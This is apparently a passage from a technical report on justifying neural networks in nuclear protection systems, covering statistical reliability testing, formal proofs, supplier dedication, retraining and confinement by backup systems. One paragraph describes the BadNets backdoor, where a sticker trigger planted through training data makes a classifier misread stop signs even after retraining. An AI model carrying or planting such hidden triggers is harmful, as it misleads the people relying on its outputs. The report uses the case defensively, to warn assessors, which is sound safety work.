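People do have to read the statement that the proof establishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that these proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A program can meet that standard and still give the wrong answer. The proofs also assume a model of the processor and operating system.

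Microsoft has gone on to verify the correctness of part of SymCrypt, its cryptography library. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers, with help from AI agents, turn the published standard for an algorithm into a formal specification, turn the program into a mathematical model, and prove that the two agree. The Darlington teams did much the same by hand, using their tables.

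A proof that a program is correct always depends on something the proof does not cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a verified compression program with many random inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the proof language. The program needed the runtime to run, but the proof did not cover it. Nuclear Electric compared the machine code with the source code at Sizewell B to close a similar gap.

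For a learned component, these methods apply directly to the inference code. Its specification is exact, so an AI could plausibly write a proof that the code computes the approved function to within a stated rounding error. Combined with a verifier's result about that function, the proof would give an unbroken argument from a property of the network to the instructions the processor runs, but it would not show whether the property was the right one to verify.

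The same advance also strengthens the case for conventional software. If a supplier can prove a conventional trip program correct for a fraction of what this cost at Darlington, an owner gives up more by choosing a network instead. Nobody has yet shown such savings on nuclear protection software, and a program proved correct against a mistaken requirement would still be wrong. But an applicant would now find it harder to justify using a network for a job that a short conventional program could do.

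## Reliability claims from testing

Testing can give a probability of failure on demand (pfd) if engineers run the finished system on enough realistic demands, whereas a careful development process or a proof of a few properties can't. Engineers don't need to know how the system works inside, so testing is the most promising way to estimate a neural network's pfd. But the number of tests rises steeply with the reliability claimed, and regulators distrust claims of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands.

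### Counting failure-free demands

The demands that trigger a software fault arrive more or less at random, so we can assign a probability p to the software mishandling the next demand, even though the fault itself is not random. The software handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

A bad system can pass a short test by luck. The tester therefore chooses a confidence level C and makes the test long enough that a system with a pfd of p would pass only with probability 1 − C:

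(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

Demonstrating a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence requires about 30,000 demands without a failure, from ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999) ≈ −2.996/−0.0001. For a small pfd p, the required number of failure-free demands n is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%.

| Claimed pfd | Demands at 50% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
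| 10⁻² | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, recommends high confidence, for example 99%, when the tests help to justify the equipment itself. Showing a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests. For the plant's risk model, which uses best estimates, 50% confidence and about 7,000 tests may be enough.

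A 99% confidence level means that a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or worse would have had at most a 1% chance of passing, not that there is a 99% chance that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴.

If the system fails once, the tester needs about 66,000 demands instead of 46,000 to support the same claim. After the fault is repaired, the more cautious approach is to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the repair made no difference, according to a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, a 2025 paper. Developers may prefer to start counting again from zero, which looks strict but discards the evidence that the program was worse than they had hoped.

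### The conditions behind the formula

The formula holds only if four conditions are met:

- The tests follow the operational profile. If three-quarters of real demands come from lost feedwater, so should three-quarters of the tests.
- The tests are independent, so the result of one cannot affect another. ONR expects the system to be in an identical state at the start of each test.
- Something reliably judges whether each response was right. Testers call this an oracle.
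- The program stays the same, during the tests and afterwards.

ONR adds that the method works only for systems that respond to demands. A control system that runs continuously has no separate demands for a tester to count.

Most of the work goes into writing the test profile and building the equipment that feeds signals to the system and records its responses. The tests can also be slow. If each simulated accident takes ten minutes on the real equipment, 46,000 of them take about 320 days.

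A team from two US national laboratories and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, working with the NRC, also applied statistical testing to a control system for an experiment in Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor. They wanted a failure probability to use in a risk assessment.

### Why regulators stop at one in 10,000

*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, is the main international statement on the limits of reliability claims. Eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, including ONR, agreed that reliability claims below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system "shall be treated with extreme caution". The task force uses "shall" only where its members are unanimous. The NRC attends its meetings and publishes the document as a technical reference, but does not endorse it for regulatory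 use. The task force says its positions also apply to machine learning.

ONR's guide treats 10⁻⁴ as the best reliability figure anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, though it accepts that better techniques could change this. The limit is 10⁻³ for Class 2 systems and 10⁻² for Class 3. Without a robust justification, ONR generally accepts no claim better than 3 × 10⁻¹.

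The time testing takes is one reason for such limits. At ten minutes each, the 460,000 tests for a pfd of 10⁻⁵ would take almost nine years on one set of equipment. Claiming a lower pfd also requires more accurate assumptions. If a simulator misrepresents one accident in 10,000, and the system fails in the real version of that accident, no number of simulated tests can justify a pfd of 10⁻⁵.

An applicant can't avoid the limit by multiplying weak claims. The task force rules out using four systems with a pfd of 10⁻¹ in place of one with a pfd of 10⁻⁴. At Sizewell B, the overall requirement was 10⁻⁷, typically made up of 10⁻³ from the computer-based system and 10⁻⁴ from the secondary system. According to ONR, this relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

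Other industries set reliability targets that testing can't demonstrate. Aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing that at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running at once would still need 340 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993, and also argued against assuming that different versions of a program fail independently.

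Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking how far a record of success can support a prediction. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about the pfd before testing and so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n demands without failure, the chance that the next n will also succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one-half. A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has roughly an even chance of working for another 1,000, which is very weak support for a claim about a billion hours. To claim much more, the assessor must have good reasons for confidence before testing starts.

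### Combining tests with prior belief

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such reasons with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the pfd, and updates it after each test. Choosing the prior is difficult. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares three priors with the same average pfd of 10⁻⁴. Under these priors, the probability that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ or better is 60%, 63% and 83%. After 10,000 failure-free tests, these figures rise to about 80%, 86% and 98%. No engineer could say which of the three priors best describes their beliefs, yet the choice could decide whether the system passes.

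*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) laid the foundations of what is now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as "I am 80% sure that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁵". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief leads to the worst conclusion.

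*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example that starts from 80% confidence that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 10⁻⁵ or lower. Before testing, the other 20% could all be the probability that the system fails every time, so the chance of failure on the first demand could be as high as 0.2. After 1,000 demands without failure, that is no longer possible. A system with a pfd of one in a million could easily have survived, but it would add little risk. The worst remaining possibility is a pfd of about one in 900, which is high enough to matter but still leaves about a one-in-three chance of surviving 1,000 demands. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most about 10⁻⁴. After 10,000 demands without failure, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and it can never fall below the original 10⁻⁵.

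On their own, 1,000 successful tests support a pfd of only about 3 × 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. The two figures measure slightly different things, but most of the improvement comes from the assessor's initial belief. For conventional software, the assessor bases that belief on the quality of development and on analysis of the code. If the assessor were only 20% sure of the 10⁻⁵ claim, the same 1,000 tests would give a bound of about 7 × 10⁻⁴, and reaching 10⁻⁴ would take about 8,000 tests. A neural network has no traceable design, so the assessor would probably start with a similarly weak belief.

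Sometimes the method gives no confidence at all. The 2025 paper on collections of inference problems defends this result as showing that the evidence is too weak to rule out an unfavourable conclusion.

### Doubt about the claim itself

The same reasoning applies to a safety claim that a regulator has already accepted. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a claim that the pfd is at most q_L, which is true with probability p_L. If the claim is wrong, the pfd could be as high as q_H. The chance of an accident on the next demand is then at most

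p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H.

Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that a system fails no more than once in a billion demands, and is certain that it fails no more than once in 1,000. The probability of failure on a given demand could then be as high as about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse than the claim. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so tightening the claim to one in a trillion would make no practical difference. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives the example of a newly certified type of airliner. If 90% of such types have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have an accident on one flight in 100, a passenger who doesn't know which kind they are boarding faces a risk of about one in 1,000.

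These figures illustrate the argument and are not estimates of how often regulators are wrong. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect the data needed for such estimates. They can point to real cases, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, whose accidents proved an accepted safety claim wrong.

*Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) argues that the risk an assessor can reasonably claim is highest in early operation and falls as the system runs without accidents or surprises. This supports the existing practice of introducing new systems cautiously. A modest fallback claim also helps a great deal at the start.

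An assessor might be 95% sure that a reactor protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻⁴. If the system could fail every time when that claim is wrong, the overall bound on its pfd is about 5%. If separate evidence shows that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻² even then, the bound falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁴. Such evidence is often available for conventional software, for example from a simple design that limits what can go wrong. Most of the evidence for a neural network depends on the same data, so an error in the data could invalidate both the main claim and the fallback.

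### When successful tests lower confidence

Conservative methods can also allow for doubt about whether the tests are independent. In a nuclear example with a target pfd of 10⁻⁴, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* finds that confidence at first grows at about the same rate with or without this doubt. As successes accumulate, the confidence of an assessor who has this doubt grows more slowly, peaks and then, surprisingly, falls towards zero.

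A very long run of successful tests may mean that the system is excellent, or that the tests are so alike that passing the first almost guaranteed passing the rest. If the assessor believes that even an excellent system must fail occasionally, the second explanation eventually becomes more likely than the first as the run continues.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an exception. A reactor protection system may be simple enough to contain no faults, in which case its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is zero and the assessor would expect it to pass every test, however many are run. In the paper's example, the assessor is 70% sure that the system has no faults, and failure-free tests can't undermine confidence in a limit on its pfd.

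A short trip program can use this exception, but a neural network usually can't, because its developers expect it to make some errors. A network's assessor would have to be especially careful to show that the tests really differ. Tens of thousands of simulator runs that vary only slightly around a few accidents would not be enough.

### A network as a black box

In some ways a network suits statistical testing better than ordinary software does. A frozen network with no memory of past inputs starts every test in the same state, so earlier tests cannot affect later ones. The example network with twenty sensors could process 46,000 sets of readings in a couple of minutes on a slow processor, though simulating the accidents that produce those readings would take much longer.

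Adelard agrees that a network's failures are systematic in principle but considers it more practical to treat them as random, because nobody can describe which inputs cause them. The pfd formula also treats failures as random.

Adelard doubts the testing of networks partly because their output can vary erratically between inputs, so an assessor can infer little about how a network will behave at a point between two successful tests. This objection is serious for testing that aims to cover every case, but weaker for statistical testing, which estimates how often the network fails without predicting where, much as a pollster can estimate vote shares without knowing how each person will vote. The estimate depends on drawing the test inputs from the right population, and it doesn't show that the network will work in any particular accident.

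Adelard also thinks that people would have to judge most test results, which would make large numbers of tests impractical. That is true of many AI tasks, such as describing an image. It is much less of a problem for the fuel-margin network, because the simulator that generates each accident also calculates the true margin, and a computer can compare the network's answer with it. For a narrow task like this, a claim of 10⁻² or even 10⁻³ doesn't need an impractical number of tests.

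Published reliability assessments of learned components are at an early stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a classifier for self-driving vehicles. It treats each classification as a demand and gives false alarms and missed detections separate probabilities, P and Q. The assessor counts both kinds of error in n classifications and calculates the greatest doubt the evidence allows about whether the classifier is accurate enough. The model assumes every observation comes from a stable operational profile.

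The same separation would be useful for a reactor, where P would be the chance of a needless trip and Q the chance of a missed one. There appears to be no published pfd for a network intended for reactor protection. For the earlier hypothetical network that missed 5 of 100 accidents, the tester could claim with 95% confidence only that the pfd is below about 10%, which is far weaker than the claim a nuclear system needs.

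### Where the test accidents come from

Nearly all the accident scenarios used to test any software would come from a simulator, and the task force warns that the simulator also needs validation. If developers trained a network on the same simulator, the network may have learned a quirk of the simulated physics that real accidents lack, and more runs of that simulator would not reveal the mistake. Adelard makes a similar point about training and test data split from one dataset. A second simulator with different physical models, checked against experiments, would provide better evidence.

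The operational profile is also uncertain. Suppose the network always misses one unusual kind of leak, and this leak causes one demand in 50,000 in the test profile. The network has about a 40% chance of passing 46,000 tests, because the leak may never come up. If the profile is correct, the leak adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the pfd, which is within a claim of 10⁻⁴. But if the leak causes one demand in 1,000 in operation, the pfd is at least 10⁻³, ten times the claim. The tester can reduce this risk by running about 300 tests for each known kind of accident. If all 300 tests for one kind succeed, the tester has 95% confidence that the pfd for that kind is below 1%.

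The profile can change after the tests as well. Sensors drift, pumps wear, and owners change the fuel or the way they run the plant. If a fraction d of real demands now falls outside the tested conditions, and the network fails on a fraction f of those, then

pfd = (1 − d) × p + d × f,

where p is the pfd in the tested conditions. With p at 10⁻⁴, d at 1% and f at 10%, the pfd is about 1.1 × 10⁻³. Even a perfect score in the original tests would barely improve it. A simple pressure trip could have the same d but an f close to zero. For a network, nobody knows f. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) warns that the likelihood of such failures may be very difficult to estimate and may change over time. The network's own confidence score is no solution, since Adelard finds little evidence that such scores match the real chance of being right.

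Being able to train many networks easily also makes it easier to pass by luck. A network with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ has a 1% chance of passing 46,000 tests. If a developer trains 100 such networks, tests them all and submits one that passes, the chance of at least one pass is about 63%, although none of the networks is better than the limit. A pass then gives almost no support for a claim of 99% confidence. An assessor would therefore need to know how many candidates the developer had tested, and would do better to run the final tests on data the developer had never seen.

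Even a fair and complete test would provide only part of the justification. ONR wants applicants to justify software mainly with evidence about its design and development, supported by statistical tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) likewise argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a system, and that assessors must thoroughly understand its internal design and operation. Without that understanding, an assessor would have less reason for confidence in a network after 46,000 perfect results than in a short, readable program with the same results.

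## Bought-in devices, modifications and retraining

Evidence from development, proof and testing applies to one version of a product, and much of it depends on the owner being able to find out how the developer made the product. But plants increasingly buy digital equipment from companies that sell mainly to other industries, then run it for decades while the supplier, the plant and the software all change.

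### Accepting equipment made for other industries

Safety-related equipment in US plants normally comes from suppliers whose quality assurance meets Appendix B of the NRC's licensing regulations. A plant owner who wants to use anything else in a safety role must put it through commercial-grade dedication, which means gaining reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function. The owner can then treat the item as equivalent to one made under Appendix B.

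A 1996 EPRI guideline, which the NRC accepted in 1997, explains how to approve commercial digital equipment for safety use. The plant owner first lists the item's critical characteristics, the properties that, once checked, give reasonable assurance that it will perform its safety function. Some are physical, such as size and firmware version. Others concern performance, such as accuracy, response time and the output the device should give when it loses its input signal. The rest concern dependability, which covers reliability, the quality built into the design, and how the supplier handles changes and reported faults.

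Inspections and tests can settle most questions about a device's physical properties and performance, but not about its dependability. To assess dependability, the owner usually surveys the supplier, sending people who understand the software to examine its design, testing and version control. They also look at how many units are in service, how long they have been in use, and whether the users run the same version in a similar way. An inspector can watch a factory make hardware, but can't watch the development of software that already exists.

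The owner can skip the survey if a device is simple enough. EPRI's example is a digital meter that replaces an analogue one in the control room. It displays one quantity, has no software settings, and has worked for years in thousands of installations elsewhere. The owner buys three, tests them and reviews the product's operating record. A complex device requires much more judgement. EPRI accepts that a product may be good enough even if its developer skipped some steps of modern software engineering, but the owner must record its reasons in enough detail for a similarly qualified person to reach the same conclusion.

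Dedicating a device for one use does not qualify it for another, because the second use may require a faster response or make a failure more serious. Installing one type of device throughout a plant can also remove diversity that earlier safety analyses relied on.

### Certificates in place of a supplier survey

Surveys are expensive, and their results depend on who carries them out. The NRC's draft regulatory guide *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022) acknowledges that reviewers can judge dependability differently. Many suppliers already have certificates from independent companies showing that their products meet a given safety integrity level (SIL), and the industry proposed relying on these. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four SILs, of which SIL 4 is the most demanding.

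Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance, NEI 17-06, a certificate at the right level replaces the owner's survey of dependability, but the owner still has to check the device's physical and performance characteristics. The NRC's *10th WGDIC Meeting* dates the final guide endorsing NEI 17-06 to October 2022, and a Federal Register notice (2022) confirms that the endorsement comes with clarifications.

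Under the draft, the certifier must hold accreditation from a recognised national body. Every company that relies on its certificates is responsible for vetting the certifier, although several can share the work. Someone from the industry should observe the certification process every three years. The owner should confirm with the certifier that each certificate is valid, to avoid forgeries.

The NRC's endorsement covers the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which predates modern neural networks. That edition's software tables advise against using AI even to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A certificate would still be useful evidence about the electronics and conventional code around a network, but weak evidence about the network's outputs, for the same reason that compliance with IEC 60880 would be.

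### Smart instruments without their source code

ONR uses the term "smart device" for a component such as a sensor, relay or valve positioner with a built-in microprocessor or programmable chip. The user can usually adjust a few settings but can't add or change functions. Plants buy these devices partly because the conventional versions are disappearing from the market.

Manufacturers often refuse to disclose source code or design documents. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software lists their reasons, including trade secrets, the risk of exposing flaws and the effort involved. Nuclear customers buy too few devices to have much influence over them. The software can also be larger than expected. One sensor contained 16,000 lines of code for its own function and another 100,000 for communications.

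British operators apply the usual two legs. Slides published by Energiforsk, a Swedish energy research organisation, describe how assessors use a tool called EMPHASIS to compare the manufacturer's development process with IEC 61508. How hard the operator must press for the source code depends on the device's class. ONR gives this as an example of a graded approach, not as a fixed rule:

| Class | Development judged against | Source code |
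|---|---|---|
| 3 | SIL 1 | The operator may manage without it by doing extra tests, but should analyse it if available |
| 2 | SIL 2 | The operator should analyse it; if every reasonable attempt to get it fails, statistical testing may be appropriate |
| 1 | SIL 3 | The operator should analyse it and also carry out statistical testing |

The task force's expectations for access to the code depend on the reliability claimed. For a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻², it prefers analysis of the code. An owner who can't get the code should show that it tried to and that no conventional instrument or already justified smart instrument is available, then run statistical tests. The least preferred option is to use different instruments together, claim lower reliability for each, and audit their manufacturers to support the claim of diversity. For a pfd of 10⁻³, the task force offers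 no substitute for the code.

### A pretrained network as a commercial product

Suppose an owner buys the fuel-margin network already trained. EPRI's three groups of characteristics would apply roughly as follows.

| Characteristics | What the owner could check | What might remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | That the parameters match the approved file; the format of inputs and outputs | Very little |
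| Performance | Calculation time; accuracy in the owner's own simulated accidents; output when a sensor fails | Answers in accidents outside the tests |
| Dependability | Version records, fault reports, the supplier's commitment to announce changes | Where the training data came from, who labelled them, and how many candidate networks the supplier tried |

The British scale relies on analysts being able to learn a lot from source code, but they cannot learn much from a network's parameters. The training data and records would be more useful, but suppliers have the same commercial reasons to keep those private. A graded scheme for networks would therefore need to specify access to data as well as code.

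Adelard proposes judging data by whether they are relevant to the application, trustworthy and sufficient. An owner can't properly judge any of these without knowing where the data came from. Commercial and open datasets are often large and varied, but the mix of conditions in them is unlikely to match the plant's.

Suppliers' performance figures also need careful reading. Precision is the share of a network's trip signals that were correct, and recall is the share of real demands that it caught. The earlier network that missed 5 of 100 accidents and got everything else right has a precision of 100% and a recall of 95%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 100% precision, but recall determines the pfd.

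Training data can also give a network behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal. For *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a classifier of American road signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign had a particular sticker on it. After they retrained the network for another task, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. An owner who buys a network and retrains it on plant data can't assume that retraining removes behaviour learned from the original data.

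A network with a few inputs and a narrow function might still qualify for a modest reliability claim. The task force already allows statistical testing without source code for a claimed pfd of 10⁻², which takes only a few hundred failure-free tests. But the owner would also have to compare the supplier's process with an applicable safety standard, and the standards for learned components are mostly unfinished.

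### Undeclared networks and AI-written code

An owner can assess a learned component only if it knows the component is there. The task force warns that a supplier might replace a conventional device with a smart one without the buyer noticing, and requires purchasing arrangements that would detect the change. In the United States, Poore, Nack and colleagues studied the same problem for the NRC, using the term "embedded digital devices" for parts inside other equipment that contain software or programmed logic.

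A learned function could arrive the same way. The next firmware version of a vibration sensor might use a small neural network instead of a conventional filter, with no change to the part number or data sheet. EPRI cautions that suppliers may not closely control features outside their published specifications, so the buyer might not be told. Someone with the source code would probably notice a large table of unexplained constants, but someone testing the sensor as a black box might not notice anything. Owners could reduce the risk by requiring suppliers, in the purchase contract, to declare any learned function and give notice before adding one.

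Adelard also expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models. This is a smaller problem, because the result is still ordinary code that reviewers can read and check with static analysis. But the designers' training and experience, which EPRI's reviewers look at, are weaker evidence if a model wrote the code and an engineer only approved it. Different suppliers that rely on language models may also end up with the same mistakes, as happened in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

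### How a plant changes its software

10 CFR 50.59 lets US owners make some changes to a plant without asking the NRC first. Engineers first screen the change by asking whether it could adversely affect a function described in the plant's safety report. If it couldn't, they record why and go ahead. Otherwise they evaluate it against eight criteria, and the owner needs a licence amendment if the change meets any of them. One criterion is a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction. Another is the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any the owner has already analysed, which is why common-cause failure matters so much in digital upgrades.

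In 1995, the NRC first endorsed guidance on applying the rule to analogue-to-digital replacements. The NRC's guide to the rule lists a newer supplement on digital changes, Appendix D of NEI 96-07, dated May 2020.

The task force expects changes to safety software to meet at least the standards of the original work. It draws no distinction between major and minor changes, since a small mistake can be dangerous. The people making a change write an impact analysis that lists every part of the software and every data item the change affects, and independent reviewers assess the change's effect on safety. Testers can use the list to plan regression testing, which EPRI defines as selective retesting to check for unintended effects. The task force also recommends making one change at a time unless the changes are clearly independent.

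Suppose a protection program has 40 modules and 4,000 tests. An engineer corrects the filter in the pressure module, whose output goes only to the module that compares pressure with its setpoint. The impact analysis lists those two modules, and testers rerun the 200 tests that involve them. They can leave out the other 3,800 only if the correction affects no other modules. The task force admits that the effects of changes often spread in badly structured software, which makes them difficult to analyse fully.

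### Why retraining is not a local change

Retraining to correct one answer can spoil another, even in an estimator with only two parameters. Let x be a scaled sensor reading, and let the estimated margin to overheating, in per cent, be

y = 10.8 + 0.6x.

The channel trips when the estimated margin, y, is below 10%. In one accident, x is 2 and the true margin is 8%, but the estimate is 12%, so the channel fails to trip. In a second accident, x is −3 and the estimate is 9%, so the channel correctly trips.

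The developer now corrects the first error with one training step on that example alone. The usual method adjusts each parameter in proportion to its influence on the answer, which at x = 2 is 1 for the constant and 2 for the slope. Lowering the constant by 0.8 and the slope by 1.6 gives

y = 10 − x.

The estimate for the first accident is now correct, at 8%. The estimate for the second has risen to 13%, so the channel misses that accident instead. Every other estimate has changed too, except the one at x = −0.5.

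A competent developer would have kept the second accident in the training data, and a larger network has enough parameters to get both accidents right. But these measures preserve the network's performance only on accidents that are in the data.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured a large loss of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, so at least 33 in every 100 answers went from right to wrong. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version responding less well to an instruction to reason step by step. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over that period.

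A language model is very different from a network with twenty sensor inputs, and any nuclear developer would notice such a large drop. Smaller losses can go unnoticed when the average improves. Suppose the old network misses 5 of 100 test accidents and the retrained one misses 3. If the old network handled two of those three correctly, retraining has removed four errors and added two. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call the added errors "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They found negative flips when they replaced image classifiers with more accurate ones. Penalising the flips in training made them rarer but did not eliminate them.

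An impact analysis of a retrained network would therefore have to list the whole network. According to Adelard, the owner would have to repeat all the tests and, if the results reveal new kinds of error, may also have to revisit the hazard analysis. The tests take little computing time for a small network, but the final test needs accidents that the developer has not seen, and these are harder to supply.

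Engineers would also struggle to screen out a retrained protection network under 10 CFR 50.59, since they would have to explain why none of its changed outputs could affect a safety function. In most cases the owner would probably need a licence amendment. For a single known error, the owner might do better to leave the network unchanged and add an ordinary rule that forces a trip in the conditions where the error occurs, because that change is local and engineers can analyse it in the usual way.

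### Drift and continuous learning

Change control begins when someone proposes a change, so it isn't triggered by drift, the gradual movement of a network's inputs away from its training data. Adelard points out that staff may keep trusting a network because it worked well in its first years. An owner would need to compare current readings with the training data at regular intervals and repeat the assessment if the difference is large enough.

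Developers can prepare for some drift by training on more varied data. Adelard says this gives lower accuracy now than data that closely match today's plant, but the accuracy should last longer. This is usually the more sensible choice for a protection system that an owner hopes to leave unchanged for years.

Ordinary maintenance can cause the same problem as drift. If an owner replaces a pressure sensor with another model of the same accuracy, a conventional trip program should work as before. But a network might respond to a difference in the noise pattern, so the owner would have to show that the old training and test data still represent the plant. Adelard suggests that maintaining the justification for a learned component may be practical only where the owner expects very few changes to the component or its surroundings.

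Continuous learning would deal with drift, but it conflicts with existing practice. The task force requires a safety system's program and fixed data to be stored in read-only memory, so that neither a person nor a fault can alter them while the system is running. Four channels that each learned from their own sensors would also slowly become four different networks, all untested. Adelard would limit continuous learning to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the network might later do.

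### Approving updates in advance

Medical regulators had a similar problem. If every significant retraining needs a new application, a manufacturer has a reason to leave known weaknesses in place. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a further application.

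The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain. The manufacturer should describe each planned modification specifically enough to test it. A protocol should cover how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, evaluate the result and release it. An impact assessment should weigh the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and together. If a retrained version fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should not release it, and a significant change outside the plan goes back to the FDA.

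A plan for the fuel-margin network might let the owner retrain it at each refuelling on simulated data for the new fuel, as long as the inputs, outputs and number of units stayed the same. The new version would have to trip in every accident on a fixed list and pass a fresh set of random tests. It could then run beside the old version for several months, with no power to act, before the owner installed it one channel at a time.

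Nuclear practice already has something like this for conventional software. Protection systems need new calibration data as the fuel burns up, and engineers can adjust the setpoints in Darlington's redesigned software within their proven ranges. Unlike those settings, a network's parameters have no physical meaning or approved range, so the plan would limit how the owner retrains the network and set the tests it must then pass, but could not directly limit what it learns.

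The case for each update would therefore depend almost entirely on the tests, which are easier to arrange in medicine. A hospital can collect thousands of new scans and later find out which patients were ill. For a reactor, the evidence would come mostly from a simulator.

Small losses could also accumulate across updates. If the plan allowed each version to miss one more accident in 1,000 than the version before it, ten updates could add 10⁻² to the probability of failure on demand without breaking the rule. The owner should compare each new version with the first approved version as well as the previous one.

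Such a plan would work best for networks that advise staff or predict maintenance needs, where updates are likely to be frequent and the plant can tolerate some errors. In Britain, an operator might be able to include one in its existing arrangements for controlling modifications under Condition 22 of the site licence. For a protection system, an owner would need a much stronger reason to retrain than a slightly better average score. Reviewing each new version individually also still looks safer than approving changes in advance.

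## Confining a learned component with limits, monitors and independent backup

An owner who can't show that a neural network is reliable enough may still be able to show that the plant is safe when the network is wrong. Designers can limit what the network can do, check it with simpler equipment, and provide a separate backup system. Adelard expects that justifying any learned component in a nuclear plant will mainly mean justifying the system around it, because evidence about the network itself will rarely be strong enough.

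Adelard sets out three claims that an operator could make about a network's failures:

- The plant can tolerate them, because no output of the network leads to a hazard.
- They could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people prevent it.
- They could cause a hazard, but the network prevents or reduces greater risks, so the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

An operator can make different claims for different hazards of the same system. Each claim still needs some evidence that the network works, because a component that usually fails is hard to justify even if its failures are harmless.

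### Feedwater control with a protection system behind it

Nuclear plants already confine their control systems with a separate protection system. In a pressurised-water reactor, hot coolant from the core boils water in a steam generator, and a controller adjusts the flow of feedwater to replace what boils away. Suppose the controller holds the water level at 50% of the measured range. If the level falls to 25%, the protection system shuts down, or trips, the reactor because the steam generator may soon be unable to cool it. Suppose the plant's owner then adds a neural network that makes small adjustments to the feedwater flow to keep the level steadier.

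Before the change, feedwater upsets call for a trip once in ten years, and the protection system has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴. The frequency of unprotected upsets is

0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ per year.

If the network turns out badly and upsets rise to one a year, the frequency becomes

1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴ per year.

The plant's risk is now ten times higher, although the protection system has not changed. To get back to 10⁻⁵, the owner would need a protection system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵, which is better than ONR thinks anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based system. Adelard notes in its route map that a network with no safety function can still increase risk if it fails often, because its failures put stress on other plant systems and on the operators.

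The pfd of 10⁻⁴ also applies to a particular mix of demands. If testers estimated it from the faults the plant had before the change, and the network now causes nine upsets in ten, the tests barely covered the kinds of demand that are now most common. For example, the network might swing the flow up and down until the level drops while steam pressure is also unusual. Analysts would have to add such upsets to the accident analysis and test the protection system against them.

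### One sensor for both systems

This multiplication is not valid when the systems share a sensor. Suppose the control and protection systems use the same water-level sensors, and the sensors all start to read too high. The control system cuts the feedwater and the real level falls, but the protection system receives the same high readings and does not trip the reactor.

If one upset in 1,000 starts like this, the frequency of unprotected upsets is

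0.999 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³ per year,

or eleven times the previous figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared fault, so even a perfect trip program would hardly help. The owner would have to reduce shared faults to one upset in 10,000 before they contributed no more than all the other failures to trip.

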